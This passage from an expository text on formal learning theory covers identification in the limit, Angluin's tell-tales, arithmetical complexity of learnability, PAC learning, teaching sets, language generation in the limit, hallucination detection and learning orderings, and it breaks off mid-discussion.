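The theorem shows that no learner can always succeed if the possible languages include every finite set of sentences and some infinite set. Nobody thinks that children treat all these sets as possible languages, so writers who take the theorem to show that children must be born with knowledge of grammar claim more than it proves. The theorem also assumes that the sentences may come in any order, including the one the demon chooses, and Gold himself showed how much this assumption matters. Suppose a primitive recursive function, a simple kind of program that always halts, generates the text. A program can list all such functions, so the learner can conjecture the first one that has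 produced the text so far. She eventually settles on a function that generates the whole text, which gives her a grammar. She can therefore identify every language that has a grammar.

### The infinite language and the TD condition

The theorem also follows from the topological criterion that Baltag and colleagues proved for finding the true state of the world. Here the states are the languages in the family. A linguist can observe only that certain strings belong to the language, so the basic open sets have the form "all languages in the family that contain these finitely many strings". By the criterion, she can identify the family if and only if it is countable and every language in it satisfies TD. A language satisfies TD if, after some finite set of data true of it, further data would refute it if it were false.

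Every finite language satisfies TD. After the linguist has heard all its strings, any other language that fits the data is larger, so if one of those is the true language, the linguist will eventually hear a string outside the finite language.

L∞ does not satisfy it. For any finite set of strings from L∞, the family also contains the language with exactly those strings. If that language is the true one, the linguist will never hear a string outside L∞. So nothing she hears from L∞ makes it refutable. L∞ is the only point of this family at which TD fails. If we leave out all finite languages except {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, we get the earlier problem of finding a possibly infinite number from lower bounds.

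### Angluin's tell-tales

The computer scientist Dana Angluin found the general criterion in 1980, long before the topological version. As *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) states it, every language L in the family must have a "tell-tale", a finite set S of its strings such that no language in the family that contains S is a proper part of L. This is the TD condition in terms of strings. Once the linguist has heard the tell-tale, no language in the family that is a proper part of L fits the data, so if L is wrong, some later string will fall outside it.

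If the linguist identifies the family, every L in it has a locking sequence, after which no further string from L makes her give up L. The strings in this sequence form a tell-tale for L. If they did not, the family would contain a proper subset L′ of L that includes all of them. If she heard the sequence and then a text for L′, she would hear only strings from L, so she would stay with L forever and fail on L′. Every language in an identifiable family therefore has a tell-tale. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) extends this kind of argument to learners who need only come close to the right language, for any way of measuring distance between languages.

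Conversely, suppose that every language on a list has a tell-tale. The linguist conjectures the first language that contains everything she has heard and whose tell-tale she has heard in full. If a wrong language earlier on the list than the true one lacks some true string, she eventually hears that string and rules the language out. If it contains the whole true language and more, its tell-tale includes a string that is not in the true language, so she never hears the tell-tale in full. She therefore eventually passes over every wrong language that comes before the true one, and settles on the true one.

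The pattern languages meet this criterion and are therefore identifiable from text. A pattern is a row of symbols and variables, and its language consists of the strings we get by replacing the variables with nonempty strings. The pattern 0x, for example, gives all strings that begin with 0 and have at least one more symbol, and xx gives all strings that consist of a nonempty string written twice. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, the strings 00 and 01 are a tell-tale for 0x. A pattern cannot be longer than any string it produces, so the only patterns that produce both are 0x, xy and x, and the last two give larger languages than 0x does. Every other pattern also has a finite tell-tale. Only finitely many patterns produce any given string in its language, so that string belongs to only finitely many pattern languages that are proper subsets of the pattern's own, and one further string is enough to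 exclude each of them.

A family can be unidentifiable even if all its languages are infinite. The languages "every string except s", one for each string s, form an identifiable family, because none contains another and so even the empty set is a tell-tale for each. Adding the language of all strings makes the family unidentifiable, because the new language has no tell-tale. Any finite set of strings is also contained in another language of the family, one that omits only a string outside that set.

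Angluin's theorem for computable learners requires not only that tell-tales exist but also that a program can list the members of each one. The program need not indicate when a tell-tale is complete, and the learner uses the part listed so far.

Both versions assume that the learner remembers everything she has heard. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives three languages that a learner cannot identify if each new conjecture depends only on the last conjecture and the latest string. They are L1 = C ∪ {1}, L2 = C ∪ {2} and L3 = C ∪ {1, 2}, where C is the set of all multiples of three. The proof is short if texts may repeat strings forever. After she settles on a language, any of its strings can recur, so none of them may change her conjecture. She can therefore never leave L3, which contains the other two. Now suppose she has heard 1 and is at L1, and then hears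 2 once, followed only by multiples of three. She must move to L3 as soon as she hears 2, because the multiples of three would keep her at L1 or L2. So 2 always takes her from L1 to L3, and in the same way 1 always takes her from L2 to L3. Her starting conjecture must be one of the three languages. If it is L1, a text for L2 that begins with 2 moves her to L3, where she stays. If it is L2, a text for L1 that begins with 1 does the same. If it is L3, she never leaves it.

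### Grading a hypothesis and grading learnability

All the grades so far apply to hypotheses. Logicians also use the arithmetical hierarchy to grade the question of whether a family of languages is learnable, meaning that some learner could identify it. The input is then a program that describes the whole family, not data about a language. The grade applies to the set of all programs whose families are learnable, which logicians call an index set.

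The two grades can differ widely. In any learnable family, each hypothesis "the language is L" is decidable in the limit, so it is Δ2 relative to the family. But Beros (2013), in *Learning Theory in the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that deciding whether a family is learnable in the limit is Σ4-complete. The Σ4 grade applies to classifying families as learnable or unlearnable, not to learning a language within a family.

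In Beros's setting, a program describes a family of languages by listing pairs of a number i and a string, each meaning that the string belongs to language number i. The learner must also be a program, and it receives only text. He graded four standards of success.

| Standard | What the learner must do on every text | Grade of "is this family learnable?" |
|---|---|---|
| Finite learning | Make a single conjecture, after waiting as long as necessary, and be right | Σ3-complete |
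| Learning in the limit | Settle on one correct grammar | Σ4-complete |
| Behaviourally correct learning | Conjecture only correct grammars from some point on, perhaps different ones forever | Σ5-complete |
| Anomalous learning | Settle on one grammar that is wrong about at most finitely many strings | Σ5-complete |

A looser standard for learning makes more families of languages learnable, but it also makes the learnable families harder to recognise, so their complexity grade rises.

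Kelly's table of standards applies to these questions if we treat the program that describes the family as the first observation and let the logician compute forever. Finite learnability is Σ3-complete, so a program can gradually refute the claim that a family is finitely learnable, but no program can gradually verify it. For the other three standards of learnability, no program can gradually verify or gradually refute that a family meets them.

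### Where the quantifiers come from

A family of languages is learnable in the limit if there is a program a that always returns a conjecture and such that, for every program k and every number i, if k produces a text for language i, then a's conjectures on that text settle on a correct grammar for language i. We can count the quantifiers from the inside out.

- "k produces a text for language i" is Π2. For every position there is a stage by which k has put a string there and the string has turned up in language i, and for every string of language i there is a position where k puts it.
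- "The conjectures settle" is Σ2, because there is a stage after which all conjectures are the same.
- "This grammar is correct" is Π2. For every string that the grammar lists, there is a stage at which it turns up in language i, and the other way round.

If we simply joined the last two claims into "there is a stage after which the conjecture stays the same and is correct", we would get a Σ3 condition and in the end a Σ5 formula. Beros avoids this by saying that the conjectures settle and that each conjecture is either correct or replaced later by a different one. The second half is Π2, so the whole condition combines Σ2 and Π2 claims and lies in Δ3. Putting "for every k and i" in front makes it Π3, and "there is a program a" makes it Σ4. (The requirement that a always returns a conjecture has to stand outside the "if". Beros prints it among the conditions inside, where a program that never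 returns anything would satisfy the formula for every family.)

The formula covers only texts that a program k can produce, although the learner must succeed on all texts. A quantifier over all infinite sequences would take the question out of the arithmetical hierarchy. Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that if some program identifies a family from all computable texts, then some program identifies it from all texts. So restricting the texts to computable ones makes learning no easier. Restricting them to primitive recursive ones does, because a program can list the primitive recursive functions but cannot list exactly the programs that always halt.

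For anomalous learning, the formula also needs "there is a finite set of strings about which the grammar is wrong". This quantifier comes after "for every k and i", so it cannot merge with "there is a program a", and it raises the grade to Σ5. For behaviourally correct learning, the extra level comes from the claim that all conjectures list the same strings from some point on. This claim is Σ3 because comparing two grammars already takes two quantifiers. Beros also could not get an upper bound here from computable texts alone, so he proved that it is enough to consider texts that a program can approximate in the limit.

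A family of languages is finitely learnable if some program makes a conjecture on some data from every language in the family and its first conjecture is always correct. There is no need to describe how its conjectures settle. Correctness is Π2, and the existential quantifier over programs makes the whole claim Σ3.

### A family that only just fails

These formulas give upper bounds. To show that the Σ4 grade cannot be lowered, Beros starts from a family of sets of numbers that no program can learn in the limit, but some program can learn in the behaviourally correct sense. For each x, the family contains the half-line {x, x + 1, x + 2, …} and the interval from x to x + n, where n is how many different numbers program x lists if it runs forever. If n is infinite, these are the same set.

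A learner can take x to be the smallest number it has seen. It then runs program x and counts the numbers listed so far. If the count is at least the distance from x to the largest number in the data, the learner conjectures the interval, and otherwise the half-line. (Beros's rule uses the largest number listed instead of the count, which gives the wrong answer for some finite intervals.) If n is finite, the learner settles on the right answer. If n is infinite, it may switch between the two grammars forever, but both are correct.

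No program can settle on one grammar for each of these languages. If one could, then by Angluin's theorem some program would list a tell-tale for every half-line. Let m be the largest number in the tell-tale for the half-line from x. If program x lists at least m − x numbers, then the interval contains the tell-tale and lies inside the half-line, so by the definition of a tell-tale the interval equals the half-line. Program x therefore lists infinitely many numbers exactly if it lists at least m − x. A program could check this in the limit, and so decide in the limit whether any given program lists infinitely many numbers. That question is Π2-complete, so no program can decide it in the limit.

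A learner with unlimited computing power can identify the family because every language in it has a tell-tale. When n is finite, the numbers x and x + n + 1 form a tell-tale for the half-line. A computable learner fails because it cannot find the tell-tales.

Beros turns any Σ4 question into a family of languages. If the answer is no, the new family contains every member of the unlearnable family, so it is unlearnable too. If the answer is yes, the new family has only finitely many infinite members, and a learner can tell these apart from the finite ones. Deciding whether the new family is learnable would therefore answer the original question.

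### Learning from random examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model, now known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the learner sees labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution. She chooses what share of further examples her conjecture may mislabel and how likely it must be to stay within that limit. There must then be a single sample size that is enough to achieve this for every distribution.

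Under mild conditions, a class of hypotheses is PAC learnable if and only if its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Half-planes, for example, can label three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on a line, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

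PAC learnability and identifiability from text do not imply each other. The languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa}, … together with L∞ have VC dimension 1, because any of them that contains a string also contains the shorter ones, but no learner can identify them all from text. The finite languages are identifiable from text, but their VC dimension is infinite, because every way of labeling a finite set of strings matches some finite language.

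PAC learnability is also easier to recognise. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, considers classes of computable functions that label each natural number 0 or 1. The VC dimension of such a class is less than d if every set of d points has a labelling that no function in the class produces. This is a Π1 claim because d points have only finitely many labellings, so the claim that the VC dimension is finite is Σ2. Sterkenburg credits Marcus Schaefer with observing in 1999 that the question is Σ2-complete. A program can therefore verify PAC learnability in the limit. It searches for sets of points that the class can label in every way, returns 0 whenever it finds a larger such set than before, and returns 1 otherwise.

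Calvert (2014), in *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, found that deciding whether a class is PAC learnable is Σ3-complete. His points are infinite binary sequences, which can represent real numbers or points in the plane. A program can confirm that such a point lies outside a given region but may never be able to confirm that it lies inside, and this uncertainty adds a level to the complexity. He also had to separate learnability from the harder question of whether a program describes a class of the required kind, which is itself Π3-hard. He therefore grades learnability on the assumption that the program does describe such a class, just as a hypothesis about data is graded relative to background assumptions.

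The grade also depends on whether the learner must be a program. Sterkenburg defines a strong computable version of PAC learnability, in which the learner is a program and another program computes how many examples are enough. He proves that a class meets this standard if and only if its VC dimension is finite and some program can always find a hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on a given sample. Requiring such a program to exist raises the grade to Σ3, and Sterkenburg shows that this version is Σ3-complete. For the lower bound, he takes a set W of numbers that some program lists. The class contains, for each i in W, the function that labels every number below i with 1 and all others with 0, and also the function that labels everything 1. Every such class has VC dimension at most 1, so it is PAC learnable. But a program can learn it in the strong sense only if some program can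 decide which numbers are in W, and whether such a program exists is a Σ3-complete question. Sterkenburg leaves open whether requiring a computable sample size makes any difference, so the grade of computable PAC learnability without that requirement is also open.

These comparisons need some caution because the classes are represented by different kinds of programs. Beros's programs only list the strings of each language, while Sterkenburg's compute the label of every number. Having computable labels makes many questions about a class easier to answer.

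Under nearly any definition of learnability, no program can decide whether a class is learnable. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide a nontrivial question about what other programs compute, and Sterkenburg applies this to programs that list classes. He also concludes that if the standard axioms of set theory prove no false statements about numbers, then they neither prove nor refute learnability for infinitely many classes. Otherwise, a program could settle every case by searching through all proofs.

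*On statistical learning of graphs* (2025) measures how complex it is to tell which infinite graphs have statistically learnable copies, using the Borel hierarchy and, for graphs that a program can compute, the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Learning from a teacher

Data can come from a demon that chooses the worst examples, from a random source, or from a teacher who chooses helpful ones. A teaching set for a language is a finite set of labelled strings that fits this language and no other in the family. Beros and colleagues graded several questions about teaching for families of languages that a program can list.

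| Requirement on the family | Grade |
|---|---|
| Every language has a finite teaching set | Π4-complete |
| Every language has a teaching set, and one number bounds the size of them all | Σ5-complete |
| For every set of strings, in the family or not, a bounded number of labels leaves at most one language in the family | Σ3-complete |
| The same, with positive examples only, for every nonempty set | Π2-complete |

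The first two grades, Π4 and Σ5, follow directly from the definitions. Whether a given finite set of strings distinguishes one language from all the others is a Π2 question. Adding "there is such a set" makes it Σ3, and adding "for every language" makes it Π4. If one bound has to work for all languages, adding "there is a bound" in front makes it Σ5. Both grades stay the same if the teacher may use only positive examples.

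The grades in the last two rows are low because very few families meet the requirements. The families that meet the third row's requirement are exactly the finite ones, and those that meet the fourth row's are exactly the ones in which any two different languages have no string in common.

If every language in a family has a finite teaching set, then a learner with unlimited computing power can identify the family from text without a teacher. The positive strings in a teaching set for L form a tell-tale, because any proper subset of L in the family that contained them would also lack every string that L lacks, and so would fit the whole teaching set, which only L does. The converse is false. The finite languages are identifiable from text, but none has a finite teaching set, because adding a new string that is not in the set gives another finite language that fits it.

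Requiring a teaching set for every language can be too strict even for very simple families. In the family consisting of the empty language and the languages {1}, {2}, {3} and so on, one example is enough to teach any non-empty language, but no finite number of examples teaches the empty one, since a number the teacher has not mentioned might still belong to it. Recursive teaching solves this by teaching the languages in an agreed order and ignoring those that came earlier. If the empty language comes last, it needs no examples. Beros and colleagues proved that deciding whether a family can be taught this way, one language at a time and with a bounded number of positive examples for each, is Σ4-complete. They left open the grade of the original version, which uses labelled examples.

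## Producing new sentences without identifying the language

Gold's linguist has to name the language she hears, and for many families of languages no method can do that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) keeps Gold's model but requires the linguist only to speak the language, not to name it. She knows a family of languages, hears a text for one of them, and after each string must say a string herself. She generates the language in the limit if, from some point on, every string she says belongs to the language and is one she has not yet heard. Nobody tells her whether her strings are correct.

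The languages must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can generate in the limit from every countable family of infinite languages. The infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages are both such families, although no learner can identify either family from text.

### A family with one string missing

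With all possible strings numbered 1, 2, 3, …, the unidentifiable family from earlier consists of the language of all strings and, for each n, the language of all strings except string n. Whether a string is missing is a Σ2 question ("there is a string that never turns up"), and it is as hard as the question of whether there are only finitely many black swans. We can translate a sequence of swans into a sequence of strings by withholding one string at a time, releasing it when a black swan appears, and then withholding the next.

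Two obvious strategies for generating fail here. If the linguist says only strings that belong to every language consistent with the data, she has nothing new to say, because for every string she has not heard, some candidate lacks exactly that string. If she instead speaks from the first language on a list that is consistent with the data, she may never leave a wrong one. Suppose "all strings" heads the list, so that it is consistent with any data. If the true language lacks string 3 and she always says the lowest-numbered string she has not heard, she ends up saying string 3 forever.

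Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method has three steps after each new string.

1. At step t, take the first t languages on the list and strike out those that lack a string she has heard.
2. Among the rest, keep only those that lie inside every remaining language ahead of them on the list. These are the "critical" languages.
3. Say the lowest-numbered unheard string of the last critical language.

Suppose the list is "all strings", "all but string 1", "all but string 2" and so on, and string 3 is missing.

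| Step | Strings heard | Last critical language | She says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all strings | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | all strings | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | all strings | 3 (wrong) |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | all but string 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | all but string 3 | 7 |

She makes no mistakes after step 3. "All but string 9" may still fit the data at step 10, but it is not critical because it contains string 3 and so does not lie inside "all but string 3". If no string were missing, she might sometimes avoid a string unnecessarily, but every string she produced would be valid.

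The general proof follows the same lines. Let K be the true language. Any earlier language on the list that does not contain K lacks some string of K, and she strikes it out when she hears that string. After that, every remaining earlier language contains K, so K stays critical. Each critical language lies inside the critical languages before it, so the last one is K or a subset of K, and every string in it is valid. She never has to find out which critical language is K.

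Step 2 compares infinite languages, which a program cannot do in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program compares only the first m strings of each language and raises m until it finds an unheard string in the last language that passes the comparison. As m grows, the last language to pass can only change to one earlier in the list, so the search ends. The program only needs a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. So if one program decides membership for a whole list of infinite languages, the family is generatable, and the question that Beros graded Σ4-complete for identification is trivial for generation.

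### Finite and uncountable families

If the family is finite, the linguist can know in advance how many different strings she needs to hear. Let m be the size of the largest finite intersection of languages in the family (0 if there is none). After she has heard m + 1 different strings, the languages that fit them have more than m strings in common, and hence infinitely many, so she can produce any of these she has not yet heard. No such bound exists for identifying the language, even when the family contains only "all strings" and "all strings of even length", because a text for the first can begin with arbitrarily many strings of even length.

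No learner can generate the family of all infinite languages, because at each step the demon can show a string that neither of them has used. The strings he shows form an infinite language that contains none of the learner's new strings. According to *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025), the result also holds for randomised learners.

In *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition under which an arbitrary family of languages is generatable. The condition uses a finite set of strings from each language, called its witness. A language is active if it contains every string the linguist has heard and she has heard its whole witness. A family is generatable if and only if witnesses can be chosen so that, whatever finite set of strings she has heard, either no language is active or the active languages have infinitely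 many strings in common.

If there is such an assignment, she says an unheard string that all active languages share. Once she has heard the true language's witness, that language is active, so the string belongs to it. For the converse, Li and colleagues show how to turn any successful generator into one, g, that ignores the order and repetition of the data. They also show that each language L then has a finite witness such that g(S) is a new string of L whenever S is a finite set of strings from L that includes the witness. Suppose the active languages at some stage shared only a finite set C. Then C would contain all their witnesses, so g(C) would be a string outside C that belongs to every active language. But C already contains every string they share, so this is impossible.

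A tell-tale must rule out every candidate that is a proper part of its language, while a witness only has to leave the linguist with enough safe strings. The proof also shows that, if g is computable, a program can list an infinite part of L without answers about membership, by starting from the witness for L and repeatedly adding g's output to the data. A computable learner can therefore generate a language, even when it is the only candidate, only if some program lists an infinite part of it. Some infinite sets have no such part, so no computable learner can generate them.

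Li and colleagues grade families by how large the witnesses must be. The grade is 0 if all the languages share an infinite set, and at most 1 for every countable family. For every finite size, some family needs witnesses that large. In other families, each language has a finite witness, but there is no common bound on witness size. One such family consists of all languages that contain the whole of A or the whole of B, where A and B are two infinite halves of the set of strings. If a language contains A and its first gap in B is at position i, its witness can be the first i strings of A. Languages that contain B are handled the same way, and the language of all strings needs no witness. Languages from opposite sides with first gaps i and j can never both be active, because that would require both j > i and i > j. The family of all infinite languages has no suitable finite witnesses and gets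 the top grade. The scale measures how much evidence is needed, not quantifiers or time, since the demon can delay even a one-string witness for arbitrarily long.

### Validity against breadth

The method of critical languages can leave the linguist producing only a narrow range of strings. Suppose the strings are the integers and the family consists of the set of all integers and, for each i, the integers from i upwards. If the true language is the set of all integers, she ends up saying only numbers above the lowest one she has heard. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare her early mistakes to hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent falsehoods, and her later caution to mode collapse, in which a generative model's output shrinks to a small part of what it should cover. They asked whether every method must narrow its output in this way to produce only valid strings.

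The answer depends on how breadth is defined. The linguist now offers a whole set of strings after each observation. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas answered the question for the definitions then in use. Those definitions came from their *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) and from Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju's *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

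| What her set must be like from some point on | Countable families that allow it |
|---|---|
| Exact breadth: exactly the unheard strings of the true language | The identifiable ones |
| Unambiguous generation: it differs from the true language in fewer strings than from any other in the family | The identifiable ones |
| Approximate breadth: no invalid strings, and at most finitely many valid ones missing | Those that meet Angluin's weak condition |
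| Exhaustive generation: at most finitely many invalid strings, and full coverage together with what she has heard or said before | Those that meet Angluin's weak condition |
| Infinite coverage: no invalid strings and infinitely many valid ones | All families of infinite languages |

The first two requirements make the task as hard as identifying the language, because each can hold for only one language at a time. A learner with unlimited computing power could identify the language from the set.

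Angluin's weak condition also requires a finite tell-tale for each language L, but it allows a language in the family to contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of L if it lacks only finitely many strings of L. The family with one string missing meets this condition. For this family, the linguist can offer every unheard string except the lowest-numbered one, and eventually she leaves out at most one valid string.

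The family of integers does not meet this condition. The demon counts upwards from 0 until the learner's set contains no negative numbers, which must eventually happen because the language might be "0 and upwards". He then presents −1 and continues counting until her set contains nothing below −1, and so on. The result is a text for all the integers on which her set infinitely often lacks infinitely many valid strings.

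Suppose she must also be stable, meaning that her set, counting the strings she has heard, eventually stops changing. Approximate breadth is then as hard as identification. For example, if the language contains either all strings or all but one, the demon can withhold string 1 until she excludes it, then show it and withhold another unheard string that her set still includes. She has to exclude that one too, and the demon keeps repeating this. The resulting text contains every string, but her set never stops changing.

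Allowing errors helps only if there can be infinitely many. If a generator must cover the whole language and may output only finitely many invalid strings, the weak condition is still necessary. If it may output infinitely many, it can output every string. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies cases between these extremes by limiting how often a generator may err. Allowing infinitely many errors makes more families generatable even if the error rate must be zero, and for every rate, some family is generatable at that rate but at no lower one.

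### How much of the language

A linguist can miss infinitely many strings of a language and still say most of it. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei therefore measured breadth by density, the share of the first N strings of the true language that the linguist ever says, as N grows. On some families, the method of critical languages has density zero. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei showed that even the lower density, the smallest value the share keeps coming close to as N grows, can be made positive.

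If the learner produces one string at a time, she cannot guarantee a density above one half. The demon can nearly always show the lowest-numbered valid string that neither of them has produced, which leaves her at most about half of any initial stretch of valid strings. The same output can also have high density under one numbering of the strings and low density under another.

A generator can have high density and still leave out longer and longer runs of consecutive strings, if the runs are rare enough. Lower Banach density detects this by looking at the worst stretch of each length. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds that the lower Banach density a generator can achieve depends on the family's Cantor–Bendixson rank, which is the ranking by elimination from the emerald problem. The rank does not matter for ordinary lower density. *Characterizing Local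 Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that when the rank is finite, a generator can reach a lower Banach density of one half on every language in the family.

### Detecting hallucinations

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when a program can tell whether a language model hallucinates. They treat each language in the family as the set of statements true in one possible world, and the model as a fixed set G of statements it can produce. The detector receives a text of true statements and can check whether any given statement is in G. Its verdicts must eventually settle, correctly, on whether G contains only true statements.

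They prove that a countable family allows such a detector if and only if it is identifiable. If a learner can identify the true language, the detector can check more and more statements from G against her current conjecture. Conversely, if a detector exists, the learner can run it on each language on her list, as if that language were the model's output, and conjecture the first one that fits the data and currently passes the detector. The data eventually rule out each language that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually rejects each one that contains every true statement and some false ones.

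In the one-missing-string family, a model that can produce every string is free of hallucinations exactly if no string is missing, and no learner can decide that in the limit. The family whose ith language is the set of multiples of i is identifiable, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers heard so far eventually settles on i. It therefore has a detector, and Karbasi and colleagues are mistaken in giving it as an example of a family without one.

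Karbasi and colleagues show that detection becomes possible for every countable family if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector outputs "no hallucinations" until it receives a labelled falsehood that is in G, so it changes its answer at most once. In the terms used for ravens, "the model hallucinates" is now verifiable and "the model does not hallucinate" is refutable. No finite number of labels proves a model free of hallucinations if it can produce infinitely many statements.

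Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. The support is limited because their theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, while human raters label only a small sample.

The impossibility result is also narrower than its title suggests, since it depends on allowing G to be infinite. A detector that has to judge a single statement can be right in the limit by calling it false until it appears in the text. The same method works for any finite G, such as the output of a model whose answers have a maximum length. This detector would be useless in practice, because it calls every true statement false until that statement appears in the text. The obstacle to a practical detector is the amount of data it needs, which the theorem does not measure.

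### What the models leave out

Convergence in the limit does not bound the number of examples a learner needs. *Language Generation: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (2025) finds that this number can be exponential even for simple finite families, where a bound exists in advance. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when examples are drawn independently at random, the probability of failing to generate with exact breadth can fall exponentially with the number of examples, provided that the family is identifiable. The constants depend on the unknown distribution, so the result gives no sample size for a particular case. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites Angluin's 1988 result that the same families are identifiable from random examples as from a text.

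Real training data contain errors and gaps. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) shows that for every i, some family of languages can be generated when the data contain i false examples but not when they contain i + 1. It also gives a family that can be generated with any number of false examples if the learner knows that number, but not otherwise.

Omitting strings from the text can matter as much. In an example from *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), each language with one number missing also contains the marker −2, while the language with no number missing contains −1 instead. A complete text eventually includes the marker, so the family is identifiable. If the text may omit some strings, it can omit the marker, and the learner must again decide from the numbers alone whether the language is missing one.

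The basic model also has no probabilities or prompts. The linguist may say any valid string, however unusual, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts that have arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language. With prompts, even a finite family no longer guarantees an advance bound on how many strings the linguist must hear. Suppose two languages both contain every string that begins with a, but among strings beginning with b, one contains only those of odd length and the other only those of even length. However many strings beginning with a the linguist has heard, she cannot tell how to continue the prompt b.

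Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that generation is possible without any statistical regularities in language. Their theorem establishes this in the limit, but it does not explain how actual models write well after a finite amount of training.

The word "valid" also means different things in these papers. For Kleinberg and Mullainathan, a language can be the set of grammatical sentences, so a false sentence can be valid. Karbasi and colleagues need the language to be the set of true statements and the text to contain nothing else. They concede that some statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate, and argue that this must make detection even harder in practice. That argument assumes that a real detector has only the text, but it may also use reference works or the model's internal states. If the training text mixes truths with common errors, its language is the set of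 things people write, and a learner that generates that language perfectly will repeat the errors.

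## Telling infinite orderings apart

Gold's linguist can recognise a string when she hears it, because aa is the same string in every language that contains it. A logician watching an unknown ordering take shape can't identify its elements this way. It is as if someone were laying out an infinite row of identical-looking cards, one at a time, placing each new card at either end or between two cards already there. The logician learns only where each card lies relative to the others, and from this she has to work out what kind of ordering the finished row will have.

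Logicians pose this problem for countable structures in general. A structure is a set of elements with relations or operations on them, such as an ordering, a graph or a group. Two structures are isomorphic, or copies of each other, if renaming the elements turns one into the other. The learner knows a countable family of structures, no two isomorphic, and observes a copy of one of them. After n steps she knows every relation among the first n elements. She learns the family if her conjectures settle on the correct structure, whichever one she observes and whatever order its elements arrive in. A hypothesis here is the set of all data streams that describe copies of one structure.

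### Two pairs of orderings

Suppose the logician knows that the row will have either the order of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …) or that of the negative integers (…, −3, −2, −1). The first order has only a left end and the second only a right end, but at every finite stage the row has both. Bazhenov, Cipriani and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures*, give a rule that works. The learner says "natural numbers" if the current leftmost card has held its place longer than the current rightmost card, and "negative integers" if the rightmost has held its place longer.

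Suppose the cards for 5, 2, 7, 0 and 9 arrive in that order, followed by the other natural numbers. The learner does not see the numbers. After the second card she says "negative integers", after the third "natural numbers", after the fourth "negative integers" and after the fifth "natural numbers". She never changes her answer after that, because 0 stays at the left end and every later card at the right end arrived after 0.

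Within this family, "the row is a copy of the natural numbers" means "there is a leftmost card", which is Σ2. Its negation means "there is a rightmost card", which is also Σ2, so the question is Δ2. But no ordinal bounds the learner's changes of mind, just as none does for the question whether the number of non-black ravens is even. Enough new cards at one end can always make a reliable learner reverse her verdict.

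If we replace the negative integers with all the integers, which have no end on either side, the demon from the swan problem can defeat every learner by adding cards only at the ends of the row.

1. He adds cards on the right until she says "natural numbers". She must say so eventually, because if he continued like this, the row would be a copy of the natural numbers.
2. He puts one card at the left end, and then adds cards on the right until she says "natural numbers" again.
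3. He repeats the second step forever.

The finished row extends without end in both directions and has only finitely many cards between any two, so it is a copy of the integers. The learner fails because it outputs "natural numbers" infinitely often on this row.

In Gold's model, any finite family of languages is identifiable, even from text, because two different languages always differ on some string. But no single card distinguishes the ordering of the integers from that of the natural numbers.

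### Sentences that pick out one structure

Bazhenov, Fokina and San Mauro (2019), in *Learning families of algebraic structures from informant*, showed that a family of structures is learnable if and only if each structure in it satisfies some infinitary Σ2 sentence that no other structure in the family satisfies. The quantifiers in these sentences range over the elements of the structure. An infinitary sentence may join countably many statements by "or" or by "and". An infinite "or" counts as "there is", and an infinite "and" as "for all".

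By Kelly's theorem, a family is learnable exactly if each hypothesis is Σ2 relative to the family. The new theorem shows that the Σ2 description need not refer to the order in which the elements arrive.

One half of the proof uses the learner who works through a list of refutable claims. Here each claim is that particular elements have the universal properties required by one of the Σ2 sentences.

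For the other half, suppose a learner succeeds. Her conjectures control the construction of a second structure, which contains one ordering for each member of the family. At each step, the ordering that belongs to her current conjecture keeps its least element, or gets one if it has none. The others grow downwards and end the step without a least element. If she settles on the ith structure, only the ith ordering has a least element in the end. "The ith ordering has a least element" is a Σ2 sentence about the second structure, and a theorem by Julia Knight, Sara Miller and Michael Vanden Boom translates it into a Σ2 sentence about the structure she was watching. The translated sentences may be hard to interpret. Eric Martin and Daniel Osherson proved a similar criterion in 1998, but this proof also bounds the computing power the learner needs.

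For the natural numbers and the negative integers, the two sentences are "there is a least element" and "there is a greatest element". For the natural numbers and all the integers, "there is a least element" is true only of the natural numbers, but no Σ2 sentence is true only of the integers. If a Σ2 sentence is true of the integers, then some integers, say −4 and 3, have a universal property. Shifting every integer up by 4 preserves the order, so 0 and 7 have the same property among the integers. They also have it among the natural numbers, since every natural number is an integer, so the sentence is true of the natural numbers too.

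The criterion settles whole classes of structures at once.

- No learner can tell apart any two non-isomorphic infinite Boolean algebras, which are structures with operations that behave like "and", "or" and "not". An atom is a smallest element above zero. Of two infinite Boolean algebras, the one with at least as many atoms satisfies every Σ2 sentence that the other satisfies.
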